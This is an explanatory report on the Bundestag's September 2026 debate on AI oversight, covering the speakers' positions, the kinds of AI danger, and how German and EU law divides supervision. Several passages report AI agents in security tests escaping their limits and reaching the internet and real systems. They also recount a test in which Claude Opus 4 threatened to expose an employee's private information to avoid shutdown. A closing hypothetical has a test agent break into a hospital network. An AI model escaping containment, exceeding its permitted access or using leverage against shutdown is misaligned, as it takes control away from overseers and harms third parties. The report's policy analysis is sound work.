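# The Bundestag's September 2026 call for stronger AI oversight

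## The debate of 25 September 2026 and who said what

On Friday, 25 September 2026, the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, debated the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) at the request of the opposition Greens. Their co-leader Franziska Brantner called for a government plan against dangers from AI and a supervisory body that could deal with developers on equal terms. She also wanted international safety standards and a European AI fund of at least 100 billion euros. Deputies from other parties agreed that AI carries risks but did not all draw the same conclusion. The Bundestag did not vote.

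Germany already had rules for AI, most of them European. The AI Act, a European Union regulation of 2024, applies directly in every member state, and a German implementing act of 2026 names the authorities that apply it. The industry association Bitkom welcomed the German act in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), including its choice of the Federal Network Agency, the regulator for telecommunications and energy, as the central body. So a deputy who asked for "more control" in September could have meant a new institution, more staff for the present one, stricter duties for companies, or just use of the existing law.

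### The chamber and the format

Deputies in the Bundestag work in five parliamentary groups (*Fraktionen*). Each consists of members of one party, except that the Christian Democratic CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, share a group. In the February 2025 election, the CDU/CSU won 208 of the 630 seats, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) 152, the Social Democrats (SPD) 120, the Greens 85 and the Left 64. The party of the Danish minority won the remaining seat. The CDU/CSU and the SPD formed a coalition government in May 2025 with 328 seats, twelve more than a majority requires, so the Greens cannot pass anything the coalition votes against.

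They can, however, force a debate. A topical debate (*Aktuelle Stunde*, literally "current hour") is a short debate on a matter of current interest, and a single group can demand one without the majority's consent. The Bundestag's record of a sitting in October 2025 lists an earlier one held at the Greens' request ("auf Verlangen der Fraktion"). The rules have long limited each speaker to five minutes and the whole debate to about an hour. Nobody can put a proposal on the substance to a vote.

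A group that wants a decision must submit a motion (*Antrag*), a written text that asks the Bundestag to adopt a position or to call on the government to act. Deputies can amend a motion in committee and can vote it down, but even a failed vote puts each group's position on record. The Greens submitted a motion on AI safety (21/8810) some weeks later, and the chamber first debated it on 13 November (Hausding 2026, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*).

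The format limits how much can be inferred from the speeches. In five minutes, a speaker can demand a supervisor but can hardly say what powers it should have, who should pay for it, or how it would fit beside existing authorities. In a topical debate, deputies from the governing groups can also agree with an opposition speaker about the danger without committing the government to anything.

Speakers from several groups thanked the Greens for putting AI regulation on the agenda, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). These thanks were a courtesy about the choice of subject and don't indicate support for Brantner's list.

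### What the speakers asked for

ПРАЙМ's *Депутаты бундестага призвали усилить контроль за ИИ* (2026) ("Bundestag deputies called for stronger control of AI"), from the Russian state-owned business news agency Prime, summarizes an account of the speeches from the Bundestag's website. The deputies' words were translated from German into Russian and then into English, so their general meaning is more reliable than their exact wording.

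Brantner had the longest list of proposals. She wanted the German government to provide a plan for protection against threats from AI and to set up the supervisory body. "We need international safety standards and international oversight of AI," she said, adding that states could create them by working together. She wanted the European Union to take on the fund, which was to pool at least 100 billion euros over the coming years so that European countries could become independent in AI.

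Brantner's phrase about equal terms, as ПРАЙМ gives it, could refer to either legal power or competence. In the legal sense, a supervisor is the equal of a large developer if it can demand documents, order changes and impose substantial fines. But an authority may have every right to see a new model's safety tests and still employ nobody who can judge them. Fixing weak powers requires a new law, while fixing a lack of expertise mostly takes money and recruitment. The motion that the Greens tabled afterwards asks the government to strengthen state control structures and push for binding safety requirements, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026), which suggests the group wanted both stronger powers and more expertise.

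The Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) also pursue the fund's aim in a motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* ("Make Europe a location for AI"). In it they call for a stronger economy, room for innovation and digital sovereignty, meaning that Europe can use and shape digital technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The fund differs from the rest of Brantner's list because it pays for European companies and computing centres to build more AI rather than supervising anyone. Brantner asked for tighter control and faster European development in the same speech. The two are compatible, but a deputy could easily support one and reject the other.

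Ruben Rupp of the AfD said that the use of AI involves risks, but ПРАЙМ reports no demand from him. The AfD's own initiatives that year give some idea of its priorities. In June 2026 the chamber spent an hour on an AfD motion whose title translates roughly as "a national push to the top of the digital world" (Hausding 2026, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*, on the Bundestag's website). The party may also want strict supervision of AI, but Rupp's remark alone is weak evidence that it does.

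Johannes Schätzl of the SPD agreed with Rupp about the risks. He argued that they arise because companies compete to develop the most powerful models and the market rewards them for the wrong thing, since thorough safety checks cost money. A developer that tests for longer pays for the testing and releases later, while a rival that skips some of the tests reaches customers first. This puts pressure even on companies that would prefer to be careful to test less.

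If Schätzl is right, appeals to the good will of individual companies will not do much, and the obvious answer is a duty that binds all competitors. ПРАЙМ does not report whether Schätzl called for such a duty or said whether it should come from Berlin or Brussels. The omission matters because the SPD is in government, so a demand from its benches would have carried more weight than the same demand from the Greens.

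Marvin Schulz spoke for the CDU/CSU, the largest group. He said that the Bundestag must do everything it can to protect people from possible threats from AI and must keep German law on the subject up to date. He also called for effective supervision and said that the first steps had already been taken. ПРАЙМ does not explain which steps he meant, but the most likely candidate is the implementing act, which was then a few months old.

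Schulz's speech was the most ambiguous. "Effective" supervision could mean that the present arrangement is not yet effective and needs more powers, or equally that the coalition has set up the right arrangement and should now let it work. His remark about first steps suggests the second reading, but his wish to keep the law up to date allows for the first.

No speaker from the Left appears in ПРАЙМ's account. The group had set out its view in March, when Lemke, Bünger and colleagues asked the Bundestag to take the social risks of AI applications seriously in *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026). That paper focuses on AI as people encounter it in use, whereas Schätzl worried about the race to build the most powerful models.

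ПРАЙМ names nobody from the government either. The internet portal freenet attached keywords to its copy of a German agency report, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The keywords include the digital minister Karsten Wildberger, the ministry and the title "parliamentary state secretary", which belongs to a deputy who assists a minister and can speak in the minister's place. Someone from the ministry probably answered for the government, but the keywords don't prove this or show what the answer was.

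The table sets out the four speeches by what each deputy wanted to bring under control.

| Speaker | Group | Object of control | Who should exercise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franziska Brantner | Greens (opposition) | Threats from AI; the companies that develop it | The German government, through a protection plan; a supervisory body on equal terms with developers; international oversight |
| Ruben Rupp | AfD (opposition) | Risks in the use of AI, with no specific demand reported | Nobody named |
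| Johannes Schätzl | SPD (government) | Competition that rewards power over safety checks, with no specific demand reported | Nobody named |
| Marvin Schulz | CDU/CSU (government) | Possible threats to people from AI | The Bundestag as lawmaker; "effective" supervision by a body he did not specify |

### Whether the deputies called for stronger oversight

ПРАЙМ's headline accurately describes the remarks of Brantner, the only one of the four quoted deputies who asked for a new institution. It also fits Schulz's remarks if "effective supervision" means more supervision than exists now. It overstates the quoted remarks of Rupp and Schätzl, which name risks but don't ask anyone to act on them. An hour of five-minute speeches has room for about a dozen speakers, so these four are only a sample, chosen by a journalist for a short news item.

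German reports had a slightly different emphasis. The agency dpa-AFX, in *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), wrote that deputies from various groups were concerned with more safety and greater independence in AI, and its headline paired control with sovereignty. Independence is missing from the Russian headline, although Brantner's 100 billion euros were meant for it. The introduction in Rhein-Zeitung adds the question of whether developers in Germany have enough *Beinfreiheit*, or legroom. Unlike those who call for more control, someone who worries about legroom wants fewer obligations for German companies, or at least no new ones, but may still want strict oversight of the large American developers.

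Some of the ambiguity comes from the German word *Kontrolle*, which covers checking and monitoring as well as command. "More control" in a German headline can therefore mean only closer checking. *Aufsicht* is narrower and refers to supervision by an authority with a legal mandate. A deputy can call for *Kontrolle* of AI without saying whether any authority should get new powers.

Individual deputies, not the Bundestag as an institution, called for stronger AI oversight. They came from groups that disagree about a great deal, and the format of the debate did not require them to agree on a common text. Speakers from both governing groups were willing to talk publicly about AI as a source of danger. This was useful to the Greens, because any motion of theirs would need votes from those groups.

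### Control by means of AI

On the same Friday, the Bundestag also held its first debate on the AfD's motion 21/6822, "Secure Germany's borders effectively – introduce AI border protection now". *Forderung nach Einführung eines KI-Grenzschutzes* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the group wants what it calls a "technology-based border protection concept".

At the border, the state would use AI to observe the people crossing. This has little to do with the control of AI that Brantner was asking for in the topical debate, under which the state would supervise the companies that build the models. Counting mentions of "AI" and "control" in that day's proceedings would not distinguish between the two.

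A party's view on one use of automated checks does not tell us its view on another. In October 2025, Rupp signed an AfD motion against "chat control", the critics' name for an EU plan to have private messages scanned for images of child abuse, and the Bundestag's record lists him as the first to speak on it. His group opposed automated checks on citizens' messages, but a year later it proposed using AI for border checks.

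The two kinds of control overlap in one area. The AI Act classes several uses of AI in migration and border management as high-risk and sets special duties for them. If Germany adopted the AfD's proposal, the border authorities could themselves be subject to supervision of their use of AI.

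## Which dangers from AI the deputies meant

The deputies who spoke on 25 September agreed that AI carries risks, but in their reported remarks they seldom specified what could go wrong. Rhein-Zeitung introduced the debate with a question about the state's promise of protection. To keep that promise, the state would need different measures against online criminals, biased programs that reject job applicants, and AI systems that break into computers without being told to.

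### Four dangers under one word

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which someone uses AI to do deliberate harm faster, more cheaply or with less skill than before. Cyberattacks are the main worry, because a model that finds errors in software can help attackers as well as the software's owner.

A different danger comes from AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by using software, accounts or networks themselves. An agent can act outside its instructions even if the person in charge wants nothing harmful, because it may pursue the goal it was given in a way that person did not foresee and would have forbidden.

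AI can also do harm in ordinary use, when nobody intends it and the system seems to work. A program that sorts applications may reject women more often than men. A company may replace its translators with AI, or a developer may train a model on an illustrator's pictures without paying. Dependence on foreign suppliers is another danger, which Brantner wanted to reduce with the European fund.

Some cases belong under two headings. Lemke and colleagues mention the mass use of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, to make sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images), mostly of women. The users intended harm, so this was misuse. But they needed no special skill and only used a function of a consumer product, so it was also a harm from ordinary use. A prosecutor would pursue the users and a product regulator the company.

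The reported speeches fit these headings only loosely. Schätzl complained that competition leaves too little room for safety checks on the most powerful models. Developers use such checks largely to look for misuse and uncontrolled behaviour, so he probably meant those dangers, though a developer can test for discrimination too. Brantner's "threats from AI" could refer to almost any danger. The motion the Greens submitted afterwards is narrower. Its title, as Hausding gives it, translates as "Strengthen AI safety – effectively limit the risks of powerful AI systems", which suggests the Greens were more concerned with the most capable models than with software for sorting applications.

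Rupp spoke only of risks in the use of AI, but he had been more specific a year earlier. *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), the federal government's reply to written questions from the AfD about AI systems that act on their own, lists him among the deputies who asked them. Schulz spoke of "possible threats" to people, which could mean any of the dangers.

The Russian agency's summary doesn't quote any deputy on a particular incident. dpa-AFX linked the demands to the rapid development of new AI applications, but its opening sentence gives no example. Some deputies may well have been thinking of the incidents of 2026, but the quoted remarks don't prove it.

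### What had happened by late September

German journalists were already asking about agents in August. At a Science Media Center press briefing on 25 August, transcribed in *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), the moderator said that many people were probably wondering whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, endanger society. These models now act on the internet through agents as well as write text. The moderator added that even the models' developers seemed partly surprised by their abilities, for example when models got around safeguards during tests and obtained internet access unnoticed.

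*Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* ("When AI takes on a life of its own"), a 2026 post on the blog of the German peace research institute PRIF, reports that several such incidents became known in mid-2026. AI systems undergoing security tests exceeded the tests' limits and accessed real computer systems.

Nobody had wanted the systems to do this, so the incidents do not count as misuse by people, and stricter checks on customers would not have prevented them. To prevent a repeat, a supervisor would have to examine what developers do in their own test environments, possibly long before a product reaches anyone in Germany. Several incidents are harder to dismiss than a single faulty run, but they do not show how often agents behave this way.

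PRIF Blog traces the incidents to developers training agents to be independent and solve problems, after which the agents acted in ways that nobody had planned or wanted. If that is right, the fault is hard to separate from what makes agents useful. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but of little use to customers, who need agents that keep trying, even though such agents may also try to get past security barriers.

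On misuse, the AfD later focused on Mythos, a model from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Mythos can quickly find weaknesses in existing code, according to the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026).

Such an ability is hard to regulate. Keeping a model from attackers may also keep it from the people who repair the software, and banning the ability would leave errors for someone else to find.

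Deputies had also heard about misuse outside computing. The Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und KI* (2026) announces a public expert session on 8 July about a report from parliament's technology assessment office. The defence committee had prompted the report, which covers the security risks of research in biotechnology and AI and the spread of biological weapons. Karl Lauterbach, the SPD deputy who chairs the research committee, went further in Gaugele's interview *„KI kann sehr bald terroristisch nutzbare Substanzen entwickeln“*. The headline quotes him predicting that AI will very soon be able to develop substances that terrorists could use, whereas the incidents with agents had already happened.

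### The Left's case for putting present harms first

Most people in Germany encounter AI at work, in online media or in a letter from a public authority, not as an expert attacker or a runaway agent. Lemke and colleagues start from these everyday encounters in the motion they submitted for the Left on 17 March 2026 (21/4758), which is the fullest case in the Bundestag for dealing with present social harms first.

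AI models learn patterns from existing texts, images and decisions. The Left argues in its motion that they also adopt the prejudices in this training data and usually amplify them, and that nobody can trace how a prejudice affected a particular result. It cites the Dutch benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which authorities unlawfully demanded social benefits back from people whose names did not count as Dutch.

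The use of AI by public authorities also poses a legal problem, because a court can review an official decision only if it can find out how the authority reached it. The Left therefore objects to AI in discretionary decisions, where the law leaves officials a choice. A commission on welfare state reform had recently proposed using AI for such decisions.

The motion also describes harms to workers. Companies cut jobs as AI takes over tasks, and artists and authors lose commissions to models that developers trained on their work without permission or payment. Badly paid workers in poorer countries label the training data, some of which is distressing. Employers use AI to monitor their staff. The Left also cites the electricity used to train and run the models, and wants the government to limit new data centres where possible.

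The Left wants to require developers to disclose their training data and to use protected works only with permission and for appropriate pay. It also wants to ban systems that assign tasks to employees according to their behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and rate their performance. The federal administration would have to check the risk of every AI application it uses and list each one in a public register. The motion also asks for more posts at the Federal Network Agency.

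The motion's best evidence concerns the federal administration's own use of AI. Citing the government's answer to earlier questions, the Left says the administration had rated every AI application it had classified, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk, although the AI Act requires a higher class for them. It says the administration had not classified some applications at all. The Left argues that a government that wants to enforce these rules against companies must at least follow them itself.

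The claim about jobs is weaker. The motion calls the promised productivity gains doubtful, yet expects AI to replace a lot of work. Both can be true if companies dismiss people because they believe the promise, but then some of those companies will have to hire again. Two days before the September debate, experts told a parliamentary advisory council that AI was currently changing jobs more than destroying them, according to the Bundestag's *Experten sehen in Künstlicher Intelligenz keinen „Jobkiller“* (2026). What the Left says about illustrators could still be right, since total employment can hold steady while one occupation shrinks. The experts' assessment was also limited to the present. The question remained open, and the Bundestag's *Auswirkungen von KI auf den Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) lists another expert session on it under 6 November.

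### The case for acting before harm occurs

Someone who worries more about powerful models can accept nearly all of this and still disagree about which dangers should take priority. Many harms from ordinary use come to light in individual cases, and the state can correct some of them. A court can order an authority to repay a benefit, and parliament can change the rule behind the decision. A successful attack on a power grid could do most of its damage in hours. Laws and expert staff take years to put in place, so a state must start before the first disaster to have them in time.

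PRIF Blog makes this argument about agents in particular. The systems in the summer's incidents were undergoing security tests. Comparable systems in critical infrastructure, business processes or military decision-making could have far greater consequences, and even an escalation between automated attack and defence systems is conceivable. The danger grows as people install such agents in more places, and removing a system from a network that depends on it is much harder than refusing to install it. Both are reasons to set conditions early.

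This reply is weak because it relies on harms nobody has seen, and one can imagine a catastrophe to justify almost any rule. The Greens seem to have been aware of this problem. In *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“*, an invitation to an online discussion, Notz (2026) wrote that large AI companies and their executives strongly shape the public debate about AI safety. Notz argued that policy should be based on dangers for which there is sound scientific evidence, rather than on the companies' sales promises or dramatic scenarios alone.

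By that standard, the warning about agents had some support in September, because incidents in security tests were already known. Lauterbach's warning about terrorists needed more evidence than a headline. The harms the Left raised are well supported by the same standard. The Dutch scandal also suggests that such harms are hard to repair, since families driven into debt by the repayment demands waited years for compensation.

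The two positions conflict less over principles than over staff, money and parliamentary time. More staff at the Federal Network Agency could help with either kind of harm. But strict rules for the most powerful models would not have protected the Dutch families, because the authority there used a far simpler system. A ban on biased software would not have stopped the agents in the summer's tests. The Left's motion doesn't discuss agents or cyberattacks, but it dates from March, before the summer's incidents, so the omission does not show that the group considers them unimportant.

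### Questions in committee and in writing

In the weeks after the debate, deputies focused on agents and cyberattacks. The Bundestag's *Sicherheit von KI im Zeitalter von KI-Agenten* (2026) ("Safety of AI in the age of AI agents") lists an expert session of the research committee under 9 October. In such a session (*Fachgespräch*), a committee questions specialists but makes no decisions. The topic suggests that the committee saw agents as a separate problem, which the general debate about chatbots did not cover.

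The Greens' online discussion was a separate event on a similar subject. Notz announced two politicians, the Bundestag deputy Rebecca Lenhard and the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky. The outside guests were Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law in Freiburg, and Michael Kolain, a lawyer at the Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy. With two legal experts, the panel was better suited to discussing rules than to determining how often AI agents misbehave.

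The AfD used minor interpellations (*Kleine Anfragen*), sets of questions that the government must answer in writing. In 21/8325, the group asked what the government knew about Mythos and its speed in finding weaknesses, the Bundestag reported on 20 October. In a second set, which the Bundestag's *Veränderte Rahmenbedingungen für Cyberangriffe thematisiert* (2026) reported on 2 November, the AfD asked about generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) in cyberattacks on federal institutions. It wanted to know which models and services attackers use for this purpose and which ones sellers offer for it.

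Both sets of questions concern misuse by people. The second set could be more useful because it covers attacks on German targets, and a deputy who wants a German protection plan would benefit from knowing what German authorities have seen.

On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) reported the government's general position. The government sees a need for more research on the safety of powerful AI, is expanding its ability to analyse and evaluate advanced models independently, and supports common safety standards.

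This goes further than what the government told the AfD in July 2025. The AfD had asked about a test in which Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The government replied that it had no further information about the test. It named the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research, as one of its sources on such models. It referred to the AI Act when explaining what it would do about uncontrollable systems, and said it planned no national rules for AI models.

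According to the same answer, the government spent about 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethically responsible AI. It also gave 50 million euros a year to five university AI centres, which do some research of this kind alongside much other work. Rupp's group, the AfD, had asked in writing for closer supervision through better-equipped authorities and national guidelines on AI that modifies itself, although Rupp makes no demand in his quoted September remark.

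## Who supervises AI in Germany under present law

More staff and money help an authority only as far as the law lets it act. Supervision in the legal sense means the power to demand information from a company, test its product, order changes or a withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. An authority that can neither issue such orders nor impose fines can do little more than advise. If it can impose fines but cannot test products, it has to rely on what companies tell it.

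All four powers exist for AI in Germany, but several authorities share them, and no German authority is responsible for supervising the most capable models.

### Models in Brussels, systems in Germany

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks and be part of many products. A system is what somebody builds with it, such as software that suggests which emergency patient a doctor should see first. A German manufacturer might build that software on an American company's model. National authorities supervise the software and its use, while the European Commission supervises the model through its AI Office.

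Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said at a Science Media Center press briefing in early 2026 that Germany's central authority would handle the AI Act's bans, its rules for high-risk systems and its transparency rules. He said the AI Office would remain responsible for the rules for general-purpose models.

If the developer of a model also sells a chatbot built on it, the AI Office can supervise both. If a German authority cannot get the information it needs about the model inside a high-risk system, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

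| Power | AI systems and their use (national authorities) | General-purpose AI models (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Documents, technical data and, under strict conditions, source code | Documents and any other information needed to check compliance |
| Test | Inspections, samples, examination by remote access | Evaluation through a programming interface or the source code, also by outside experts |
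| Order changes | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine | Up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; up to 15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The limit is the higher of the two amounts, except that small and medium-sized companies face the lower one in the national column. Under the German implementing act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), authorities may examine a system remotely and bring in outside technicians. They may enter business premises during opening hours, and at other times only to prevent urgent dangers.

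### Duties for the most capable models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Some of these duties are lighter for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health or security.

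The law presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so one chip would need more than 300 years to reach this threshold, and 10,000 chips at full speed would need about twelve days. The threshold is only a proxy for capability, so a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding it, and the Commission can put a smaller model in the same class if it is capable enough.

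Developers of such models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Anyone who sells these models in the EU, including American companies, is therefore already legally required to carry out some safety checks, although the wording leaves open how thorough they have to be. Schätzl complained in September that the market rewards companies for skimping on safety checks.

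If a company ignores these duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million. The 15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below 500 million, and for a young company with a turnover of 100 million, it amounts to 15% of turnover. The Commission can impose the same fines on a company that refuses to hand over information or give access to its model.

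No authority licenses general-purpose AI models before their release. A petitioner had asked the Bundestag for a permanent authority to approve and control AI technologies. The digital committee considered the implementing act a partial answer, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), its report on the bill (21/6407). That description is fair, because the act provides for control but does not require developers to get approval before putting a new model on the market.

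### What began in August 2026 and what the EU postponed

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026, less than eight weeks before the Bundestag debate. New transparency duties for certain systems and for AI-generated content started the same day (Bitkom, *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts*, 2026).

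The rules for high-risk systems were also due to take effect that day, but the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), an EU regulation of 8 July meant to simplify the AI Act, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the start date of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

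In the autumn of 2026, the German authorities could act against banned practices and missing transparency, but the delay meant that the largest part of their future work had not begun. If they had little to show by September, that is little evidence that they are too weak. The delay is a bigger problem for the Left's concerns about AI's dangers, because developers of high-risk software, such as programs that sort job applications, got sixteen more months to comply.

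### How the implementing act came about

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Germany missed the deadline. The cabinet adopted a bill only on 11 February 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Hacker attributed the delay to the change of government.

The Bundestag held the first reading of the bill (21/4594) on 20 March. The record of that sitting lists Brantner, Schätzl and Schulz as speakers, so three of the four deputies whom ПРАЙМ quoted in September had already debated this law. Schulz also followed the bill through committee as rapporteur for the CDU/CSU group. When he said in September that the first steps had been taken, he was very probably referring to his own work.

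Three days later, the committee heard ten experts, including the heads of the Federal Network Agency and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). On 10 June, the CDU/CSU and SPD voted for an amended bill in committee. The AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The Bundestag passed the act the next day.

The AfD and the Greens voted no for opposite reasons. The AfD complained of a bloated bureaucracy, citing 49 million euros in extra costs a year and 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency. It also objected that the bill split responsibility among six federal authorities and sixteen in the states. The Greens considered the supervisory structures too weak and said they lacked resources, clear responsibilities and truly independent oversight. The Left called the bill overdue but said it did not give the supervisor the independence that EU law requires.

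The coalition defended its choice as the less bureaucratic one, and the CDU/CSU said it used existing structures instead of creating new ones. The SPD pointed to a first review of the arrangement after eighteen months and to a joint federal and state committee meant to keep interpretations uniform.

Committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit, favoured one market surveillance authority for the whole country. In the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, they asked for a full examination of constitutional ways to create one. On 10 July, the Bundesrat voted on whether to send the act to the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate, and decided not to. Hamburg (2026) recorded that it abstained. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) calls this decision the chamber's consent, though strictly speaking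 the Bundesrat only let the act pass.

The gazette published the act on 28 July. It took effect on 29 July, four days before the Commission's new powers.

### The Federal Network Agency and its neighbours

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) is the market surveillance authority wherever the act does not name another. The agency lists AI in the management of workers, in critical infrastructure and in education among its areas (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also checks compliance there with transparency duties and bans on certain practices. Anyone can complain to it about a breach of the AI Act, and it passes the complaint on if another authority is responsible. A coordination centre at the agency advises the other authorities on difficult cases.

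The agency's job also includes promoting AI. It runs an advice service and is setting up a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled environment in which companies, particularly smaller ones, can develop and test AI systems with the regulator's guidance. Its president, Klaus Müller, described the agency as an "enabler" for the AI sector. Helping companies enter the market and then policing them could put the agency in an awkward position, but early advice can also prevent unintentional breaches.

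In other sectors, the existing specialist authorities remain responsible. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, the state media authorities supervise it in the media, and the authorities for medical devices and machinery supervise it in those products. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, defended this arrangement at the Science Media Center briefing, arguing that the Federal Network Agency could hardly answer questions about farming or mechanical engineering.

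When a public body of a federal state uses AI, that state's own authority supervises it. Bitkom (2026) warned that this could lead to sixteen different interpretations of one European law. Hacker cited schools as an example of the underlying problem. The states are responsible for education, so a federal agency that supervises AI in classrooms quickly runs into constitutional limits.

Authorities may not fine public bodies and must normally let a body's own overseer comment before they take measures against it. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act in its tax work, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the law. If the two do not agree by the agency's deadline, the case goes to the ministry. The Left complained in March that the federal administration rates its own AI applications too leniently. The agency has fewer means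 to act in such cases than it would against a private company.

The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), estimates that the Federal Network Agency needs 43 posts, 33.2 of them for specialist work. These cost about 6.2 million euros a year including overheads. The bill adds another 6.3 million a year, mainly for software, the sandbox and a connection to the EU's database, plus a one-off 3 million. The BSI needs 13 posts, which cost about 2.5 million a year. The estimate for all authorities together is 49.0 million a year, two thirds of which falls on the states and municipalities.

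These are estimates of need, and the annual budgets still have to fund the posts. The posts may also be hard to fill. Glauner pointed out that the civil service often puts IT experts in the same pay grade as grammar school teachers and offers them temporary contracts. Hacker argued that under-resourcing an authority does not even help business, because companies then have nobody to ask for advice.

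In one case, a staff shortage would have a direct legal effect. A company that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions before its release must submit a plan to the competent authority. If the company gets no answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved. An understaffed authority would therefore let tests go ahead without reviewing them.

### The Greens' motion and the committee's reply

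The Greens had made most of their criticism before there was a bill. *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (21/2349; Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025), whose signatories include Brantner, listed 17 demands in October 2025. The Greens wanted the Federal Network Agency to have enough posts, filled soon after the act took effect. They also wanted the government to report to the Bundestag every year on the authorities' resources and on new technical developments. Another demand was a binding public register of which AI the federal administration uses and for what.

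Lenhard and colleagues asked the government to examine AI agents with regard to IT security, consumer protection, data protection and digital sovereignty, and to start a discussion of them at European level. This demand looks far-sighted after the summer of 2026. They were unsure whether existing laws fit together well enough to deal with agents, but they did not ask for any specific rule.

The Bundestag published the digital committee's reply on 10 June as document 21/6404, which has the same title as its report on the bill. The committee recommended rejecting the motion. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against it, and only the Greens voted for it. The Left abstained because the Greens had put the main demands into a newer 21-point resolution, which also failed in committee.

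The SPD gave the most substantial reason, arguing that the government's bill already met the motion's central aims and that developments in Europe had made the rest obsolete. The first claim is partly right, since the Greens themselves had wanted the Federal Network Agency in the central role, with a coordination centre and a complaints office. But the bill contained no public register of the administration's AI, and the 43 posts were an estimate, not a count of filled positions.

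The Greens and the CDU/CSU disagreed over the AI Act's timetable. The Greens' motion had asked the government to defend the original timetable in full. In rejecting the motion, the CDU/CSU thanked the government for its work on the European amendments that changed the timetable. Those amendments overtook the Greens' demand, but only because the government had been pushing for the change. The AfD called the motion a slight case of false labelling and said its real purpose was to create more advisory boards for civil society groups.

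The Greens' most strictly legal objection is about independence. The act sets up a special chamber inside the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. Its three members are the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They may not take instructions in this role, and the chamber must report to the Bundestag once a year. The Greens wanted a separate department with its own head.

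Hacker thought the arrangement might break EU law, because he reads the AI Act as giving these sensitive areas to the data protection authorities. He was speaking about the ministry's earlier draft, but the German act kept the chamber. The government's answer is that the AI Act also allows another authority if it meets the same conditions of independence, which the ban on instructions is meant to ensure. That does not settle whether three people can be fully independent in the chamber while also running an agency under a ministry. The Left also doubted this. If the Commission shares the doubt, it can take Germany to the European Court of Justice, and companies and police forces would meanwhile not know whether the chamber's decisions will stand.

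The Bundestag had already voted for strong supervision three months before the September debate. In a resolution that accompanied the act, it declared that Germany needed capable, efficient and uniform market surveillance, but it demanded only that the government check, within the available budget, how useful the agency's advice to companies is.

### An agent in a hospital network

A made-up case shows how these responsibilities work. A developer in California is testing a new AI agent that is supposed to break into practice computers on a closed network. Instead, the agent gets onto the internet and breaks into a German hospital's network. It copies passwords, and the admissions system crashes. The developer has not released the agent or the model behind it, and nobody at the company wanted this to happen.

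The hospital would call the BSI first. Under Germany's rules on network security, most hospitals must report a serious attack within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The BSI can send specialists in serious cases, warn other hospitals and order a hospital to close a security gap. None of these duties or powers applies to the developer. The implementing act gives the BSI a temporary role in AI supervision, but that role concerns the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and the BSI can only pass its suspicions on to the responsible authority.

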